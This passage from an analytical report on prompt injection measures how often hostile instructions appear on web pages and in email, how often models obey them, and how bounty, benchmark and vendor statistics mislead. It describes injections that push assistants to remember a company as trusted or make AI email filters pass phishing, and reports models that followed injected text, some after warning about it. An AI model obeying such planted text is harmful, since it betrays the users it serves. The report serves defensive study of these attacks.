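| Replacing the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing hidden instructions or secrets | 13 |

A site owner who tells AI bots not to copy a biography is using prompt injection, at least if the bot's operator wanted the text. But for someone worried about criminals, this is different from an attempt to steal a password. The 13 attempts at theft were on only 10 pages. Even if all 10 were in the Common Crawl sample, that is one page in 120 million.

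The true number is probably higher. A phrase search misses attacks with unusual wording, and a skilled attacker has good reason to avoid well-known phrases. A malicious site can also show the planted text only to certain AI agents. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login, so the search covers no private mailboxes and little social media.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, including plain text and the page's full code. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 0.6% for the two closed models and 4.2% for the three small models. The small models' rate rose to 8% when they received plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction is hidden from human readers.

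Some of the low rates in other formats occurred because full page code was often too long for the smaller models, which then produced no usable summary. In six runs, a model warned about the injected instruction but followed it anyway.

This is a rare measurement of how well injections that people have actually published work, whereas tests usually use attacks written by contestants or red-teamers. But the models only summarised pages and had no tools for sending email or deleting files, and the injections were mostly crude. The 0.6% may be a fair estimate for the crude injections that a closed model meets on the web today, but not for attacks by a skilled attacker.

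By these figures, a billion pages drawn at random from the web would include about eight with an attempt at theft, and 0.05 attempts would succeed, or one in roughly 20 billion pages. If the same eight pages carried attacks that work half the time, as some of the best contest attacks did when replayed, about four would succeed. But people don't visit pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular sites, which should reduce exposure, but a criminal can send a victim a link to a malicious page.

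Google reached a similar conclusion in a post from April 2026. It searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Its Gemini model sorted the matches, and people checked the results. Most of the injections were pranks, advice for AI summaries, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data, but Google considered them unsophisticated. It found few signs that attackers had adopted the better techniques researchers published in 2025.

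Google reported that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but, like HackerOne with its growth figures, gave no count. It attributes the low numbers to attackers weighing effort against reward. Injection used to seem difficult, and an AI system often couldn't carry out the harmful action reliably even after an attacker had taken control of it. Google expects more attacks as AI systems become more capable.

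Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with a study by the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same injection templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. The repetition may also come from many site owners pasting in text they found online. In the data of Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates account for 95% of all injections, and one of them appears on 1,018 different hosts.

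Google found text that might hijack an AI agent, but did not report any agent that obeyed it. AI News (2026) overstated this finding when it reported that web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents".

The evidence favours the explanation that attackers rarely attempt data theft on the open web, though they may try more often in places these searches could not reach.

### Hostile text in email

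Attackers can use email to reach a chosen victim, but outsiders can't search private mailboxes, so the available evidence comes from companies that filter email. What these companies count is not always prompt injection.

Microsoft (2026) built a detector for emails containing a type of invisible character that can hide instructions for an AI system. Its first version also picked up harmless messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters, so Microsoft excluded those emojis. The improved detector flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

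Microsoft examined a sample of the flagged messages and found no instructions to an AI system. About 96% of the flagged messages came from a phishing campaign offering business loans, which used the invisible characters to break up words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise them. Counting these hits as attacks would have shown a false 60-fold increase in prompt injection overnight. Most of the usual background hits came from email-security systems, mailbox providers and researchers.

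In another study, published in February, Microsoft (2026) did find real attempts at prompt injection. It reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses promoting themselves. The links were typically behind a button for summarising a page. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing instructions to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

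Criminals may also use this method. Microsoft found businesses because it was looking for promotional prompts. It confirmed attempts against real users, but it did not publish how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the instruction, so a success rate can't be calculated. Microsoft says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier attacks on Copilot no longer worked.

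A user whose assistant had stored such an instruction would probably not notice, because a biased recommendation looks much like an honest one. Most scenarios in Gray Swan's Arena also required contestants to conceal their attacks, and they did so thousands of times. Such attacks may therefore rarely be detected, though nobody has measured this for live products.

Criminals have also aimed injections at the AI tools that scan email for threats. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, sees in real email try to make these tools classify a malicious message as harmless. Sublime Security filters email, so it sees many attacks on email filters, and the share may be different for injections against browser agents or office assistants.

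A researcher told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen distinct phishing emails of a related type in a single week. The senders had hidden harmless text in the emails, such as a shoe company's newsletter or a whole romance novel, hoping that an AI filter would judge the emails by that text. "We did not see it work," he said. That is mildly encouraging, but a success would be hard to recognise, because the email may look like any other that the filter missed and its victim would probably report ordinary phishing.

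### Figures from security companies

Security companies could fill many of these gaps because their products monitor live traffic, including attacks that fail. But the most widely circulated figures often lack the information needed to interpret them.

In a June 2026 press release, OrcaRouter said that 90% of successful attacks on AI applications leak sensitive data, citing the security company Pillar Security. It also said that prompt-injection attacks rose 340% in a year, citing OWASP for the first quarter of 2026. The release gives no title or link for either source and also announces free security products from OrcaRouter.

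The release doesn't include the number of attacks Pillar observed or how it decided that one had succeeded, so readers can't trace the 90% to its original data. Even if the figure is accurate, it is a share of successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. It would be 90% if ten attacks out of a million succeeded and nine of them leaked data, and also if 500,000 succeeded and 450,000 leaked data.

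The reported share of successful attacks that leak data could also be too high, because leaks may be easier to notice than other kinds of success. If 30 of 100 successful attacks leak data, and a company notices 27 of those but only 3 of the other 70, it will report a share of 90%, three times the true figure.

The origin of OrcaRouter's figure of a 340% yearly rise in attacks is unconfirmed. The obvious candidate is a round-up of exploits from 1 January to 11 April 2026 that OWASP lists on its website, but OrcaRouter does not say whether it used that document. Calculating a yearly rise would require comparable counts of attacks in both years. OWASP's August ranking relied on public databases, in which prompt injection was uncommon.

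The release also lists security failures unrelated to prompt injection, including a serious AI-related incident in which a badly configured database exposed about 300 million private chat messages.

Public incident databases can introduce errors as well. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that attributes the promotional prompts to "over 50 companies". Microsoft had counted about 50 prompts from 31 companies. A count taken from that summary would overstate the number of companies by more than 60%.

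## Estimating a rate from selected data

None of the sources of evidence on prompt injection records every flaw or every attack. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals they can't all catch, and some of their methods can partly correct for what a search missed. Other methods can adjust a test result for differences between scenarios or products. All of these methods need information that published reports often omit.

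### Overlap between teams

Suppose two teams search the same product separately. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 5 flaws are on both lists. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20 flaws, or a quarter. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 15 flaws are a quarter of the total, which must then be 60:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to an 1896 estimate of fish migrating into a Danish fjord and notes that it works for any search by two or more people for a finite number of items. For a bounty program, it could estimate the share of flaws that researchers have found, which a count of valid reports cannot show. The two teams found 30 different flaws between them, or about half of the estimated 60.

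The estimate is rough because the overlap is only 5. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) sets out a version of the formula for small samples, which gives a total of 55 with a 95% confidence interval of about 27 to 83. The lower end is impossible, since the teams have already found 30.

The formula also assumes that a flaw one team found is no easier than average for the other to find. This is unlikely for prompt injection, because people copy published techniques. Suppose the product really has 90 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find because well-known techniques work on them and 70 are hard. The first team finds 10 of each kind, and the second finds 8 easy ones and 7 hard ones. If their finds are otherwise independent, they will have about 4 easy flaws and 1 hard one in common. The counts are again 20, 15 and 5, so the formula gives 60, a third less than the true number.

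Shared AI tools make this worse. If both teams also run the same scanner and it finds the same ten additional flaws for each, their counts rise to 30 and 25, and the overlap rises to 15. The estimated total drops to 50, even though the teams now know of more flaws.

Flaws in ordinary software also differ in how easy they are to find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the browsers Chromium and Firefox, found that the chance of rediscovery varied by type of flaw and was higher for severe flaws.

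The estimate can also be too high. If one team tests only emails and the other only web pages, they may have few findings in common even if together they have found most of the flaws. Maillart and colleagues draw on a theory that researchers find flaws others miss because their skills and mindsets differ. With prompt injection, the copying of techniques and tools probably matters more, so the estimate is better treated as a minimum. Using more teams would improve it. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says that inspections of software documents need at least four inspectors for a suitable estimate.

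There may not even be a fixed number of flaws to estimate. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) says the method can estimate how many flaws remain in code that stays the same, but may have little value if developers add new flaws faster than they fix old ones. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) finds no reason to think the supply of undiscovered flaws is limited in practice.

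### How many of the next reports will be new

Good-Turing estimation estimates the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw, without assuming a fixed total number of flaws. If a program has received 100 reports, including duplicates, and 40 of them describe flaws that no other report describes, the next report should have about a 40% chance of describing a new one. This assumes that the reports arrived in random order. The last of the 100 was then new only if no other report described the same flaw, which is true of 40 of them.

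*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzing, in which a program tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, a fuzzer had taken 447 paths through an image-processing library exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. Twelve hours later, the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had not crashed the library, and a first crash would have counted as a new path, so these figures are also upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

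A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many paths the fuzzer has not yet taken. It squares the number of paths taken exactly once and divides the result by twice the number taken exactly twice. After 12 hours, the estimated total was about 6,370 paths. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimated total was 5,408, so the early estimate was probably about 18% too high. The fuzzer changes its inputs according to what it has already found, and Böhme acknowledges that this biases the sample. Researchers are still examining how far to trust these estimators, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a test.

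Bounty statistics usually leave out the duplicates that Good-Turing estimation requires. In the example, the other 60 reports might cover 15 flaws, with four reports each. The program would then publish a total of 55 valid reports, one per flaw. Anyone who applied the formula to that total would conclude that all future reports will be new, as they would for any program that removes duplicates.

Even with the duplicates, 100 reports is a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for the largest error to expect at a chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, that error is about 52 percentage points with 100 samples and 5 points with 10,000. The actual error will usually be smaller, but a 52-point bound is almost useless for estimating a small program's rate.

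The method also assumes that future reports will come from the same mix as past ones. That mix changes when a company fixes its most-reported flaw or a researcher publishes a new technique. Payment rules can also bias the estimate, because researchers who know that a flaw has already been reported have little reason to report it again. The flaw may then look rarer than it is, and the estimate may be too high. A popular AI scanner has the opposite effect if it submits many copies of the same few findings. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, an estimate from bounty reports cannot cover attackers whose methods no bounty hunter uses.

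For prompt injection, someone also has to decide when two attacks are the same. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, counted reworded copies separately. Counting each text as a separate flaw would suggest that nearly every future attack will be new, while grouping texts by technique might suggest that hardly any will be. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) counts a failure as new if its description is not similar enough to any earlier one, and calculates an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. The limit is valid no matter when the testers stop, but its value depends on how similar two descriptions must be to count as the same.

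### Distinct techniques and raw successes

A large set of successful attacks may rely on only a few techniques. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters when developers train a model on the attacks. The study used two AI tools that learn to write indirect injections, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 560 simulated tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once in 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and produced 4,282.

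The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set and tested each copy against three unfamiliar attack methods on 40 other tasks. The most successful method hijacked 19 tasks with the copy trained on PISmith's larger set and 11 with the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. They repeated the comparison with another model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model copies correct responses. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful method hijacked. The last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own tool.

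| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's training set was larger for both models, but training on it gave worse protection in three of the four setups. This is weak evidence, because three of the gaps are only one or two tasks, and even a gap as large as 19 against 11 would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two sets were equally good and the results independent. The 40 tasks were also unusually easy to attack, because He and colleagues chose ones in which simple attacks had already hijacked the untrained Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often attacks would succeed across all tasks.

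He and colleagues think PISmith reused a few strategies with new wording. To check, they had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack, then scored how well the strategies in each tool's set explained a group of unfamiliar attacks. The scores for PISmith and RL-Hammer stopped improving early, even though the tools kept finding successful attacks. PIPETTE earns an extra reward when a working attack uses a new strategy, and its score ended much higher. It also produced the most attacks against Qwen3-4B, 8,299, so a large set is not harmful in itself. But the tools also sampled attacks in different ways, and nobody checked the scores against human judgement. The researchers do not claim that a lack of variety is the only cause.

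The distinction also matters for judging defences, because a defence can stop many attempts and still leave a patient attacker with almost as many vulnerabilities to exploit. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that PIGuard lowered the attack success rate more than MELON or Spotlighting did, but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities. MELON removed 18.8% and Spotlighting 7.3%, and none of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

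Automated attackers used by AI developers can also become repetitive. *AutoPI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender, although OpenAI requires its attacker to use more than one style. A low success rate for such an attacker is more convincing if the developer also reports how many different techniques the attacker tried.

### Scenarios of differing difficulty

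The beta-binomial model uses success rates after different numbers of attempts to estimate whether attacks succeed occasionally in every scenario or constantly in a few. It assumes that each scenario has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The average chance is a/(a + b). If a and b are large, the scenarios are much alike. If a and b are small, a few scenarios produce most of the successes.

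The share of scenarios that remain unbroken after k attempts is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

The first factor is the average chance that one attempt fails. Later factors are closer to 1 because the scenarios that survive earlier attempts are increasingly the difficult ones.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the number of attempts, k, is large, the share of scenarios still unbroken falls roughly in proportion to 1/k^a, where a is a constant. Each tenfold increase in attempts then reduces that share by about the same factor. Suppose a developer reports that attackers broke 40% of scenarios within 10 attempts and 60% within 100. The unbroken share fell from 60% to 40%, or by a third. Another tenfold increase should reduce it by a third again, to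 about 27%, so attackers should break about 73% of scenarios within 1,000 attempts.

The full formula also works with single-attempt rates. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% within 100. Fitting the formula to these figures gives a ≈ 0.37 and b ≈ 7.4, which predicts about 84% within 1,000 attempts. But the formula has two adjustable parameters, so it can fit almost any two results. Checking the fit requires a success rate for a third number of attempts.

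Feng and colleagues tested the model on jailbreaks. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one jailbreak method did worse than another on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini but overtook it by the fifteenth. Similarly, a buyer who compares products by single-attempt rates could misjudge which one better resists repeated attempts.

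The model did not fit the jailbreak tests in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), where some requests succeeded on nearly every try and many never succeeded in 100. A single beta distribution could not represent both groups, and a version that allowed some requests to be immune also failed, so the paper makes no prediction beyond 100 attempts. Prompt injection could easily produce the same pattern, since an attack that requires sending email will always fail against an agent without permission to send it. The model also assumes that the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next, which is false when the attacker adapts. The fitted numbers apply only to scenarios like those in the test.

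*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a judge's false positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge mistakes 1% of failed attacks for successes, and its errors are independent, a system that resists every attack will appear to fail at least once in 87% of scenarios after 200 attempts each.

"Success in ten attempts" usually means that at least one attempt works, but *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a jailbreak only if every attempt works, because it measures reliability. An attack that works half the time has a ten-attempt success rate of 99.9% under the first definition and 0.1% under the second.

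### From a test score to expected losses

Two products with the same test score can carry very different risks. For example, a test might contain equal numbers of attacks in emails and web pages. If 1% of the email attacks and 3% of the web attacks succeed against each product, both score 2% overall. Product A is an office assistant that mostly reads email and can only draft replies. Product B is a browser agent that can make payments. All the numbers in the table are invented.

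| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 2% | 2% |
| Hostile emails read per year | 900 | 100 |
| Hostile web pages read per year | 100 | 900 |
| Expected successful attacks | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 27 = 28 |
| Success rate in use | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Average loss per success | $50 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $600 | $56,000 |

To calculate the expected loss, the number of hostile items of each kind is multiplied by the success rate for that kind, and the sum of the results is multiplied by the average loss. Successful attacks are a little more than twice as common for Product B because of its exposure, and each one is 40 times as expensive because of its permissions, so its expected loss is 93 times as high.

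A buyer can reweight the results only if the developer publishes a separate rate for each kind of scenario. The buyer also needs to estimate how many hostile items the product will read, which is the hardest number to find. Reweighting can't help with a kind of attack that the test left out, because there is no rate for it. Attackers also respond to defences. If the company behind Product B blocks most hostile web pages, some attackers will switch to email, and last year's mix will no longer apply.

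### The minimum a report should state

Readers can use a published rate if they can tell what it measures and adjust it to their own situation. For a test or contest, they need at least the information in this table.

| What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, reasoning setting, tools, permissions and safeguards | Readers apply the rate to a product with different protection |
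| Successes, attempts and scenarios as counts, and the rule for removing duplicates | Readers compare rates with different denominators |
| What counts as a success, and how often the judge is wrong | False positives look like real attacks |
| Results for each scenario, or at three or more budgets, and whether one success is enough | Readers can't tell what a persistent attacker would achieve |
| How the testers chose the scenarios, and whether the model trained on similar ones | Readers mistake a stress test, or a familiar exercise, for ordinary use |
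| Who or what attacked, what they knew, and whether they could adapt to the safeguards | A weak attacker makes a product look safe |
| The number of distinct techniques tried and successful, and how the testers grouped them | Thousands of rewordings look like broad coverage |
| A separate rate for each kind of scenario | Buyers can't adjust the rate for their own exposure |
| All the tests of the same product, including unfavourable ones | The developer can publish only its best result |

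A bounty program can't supply most of these figures, but it could publish how many reports it received and rejected, the dates of changes to its scope and awards, and how many people reported each flaw. Outsiders could use the number of people who reported each flaw to make a Good-Turing estimate without learning how any of the attacks worked.
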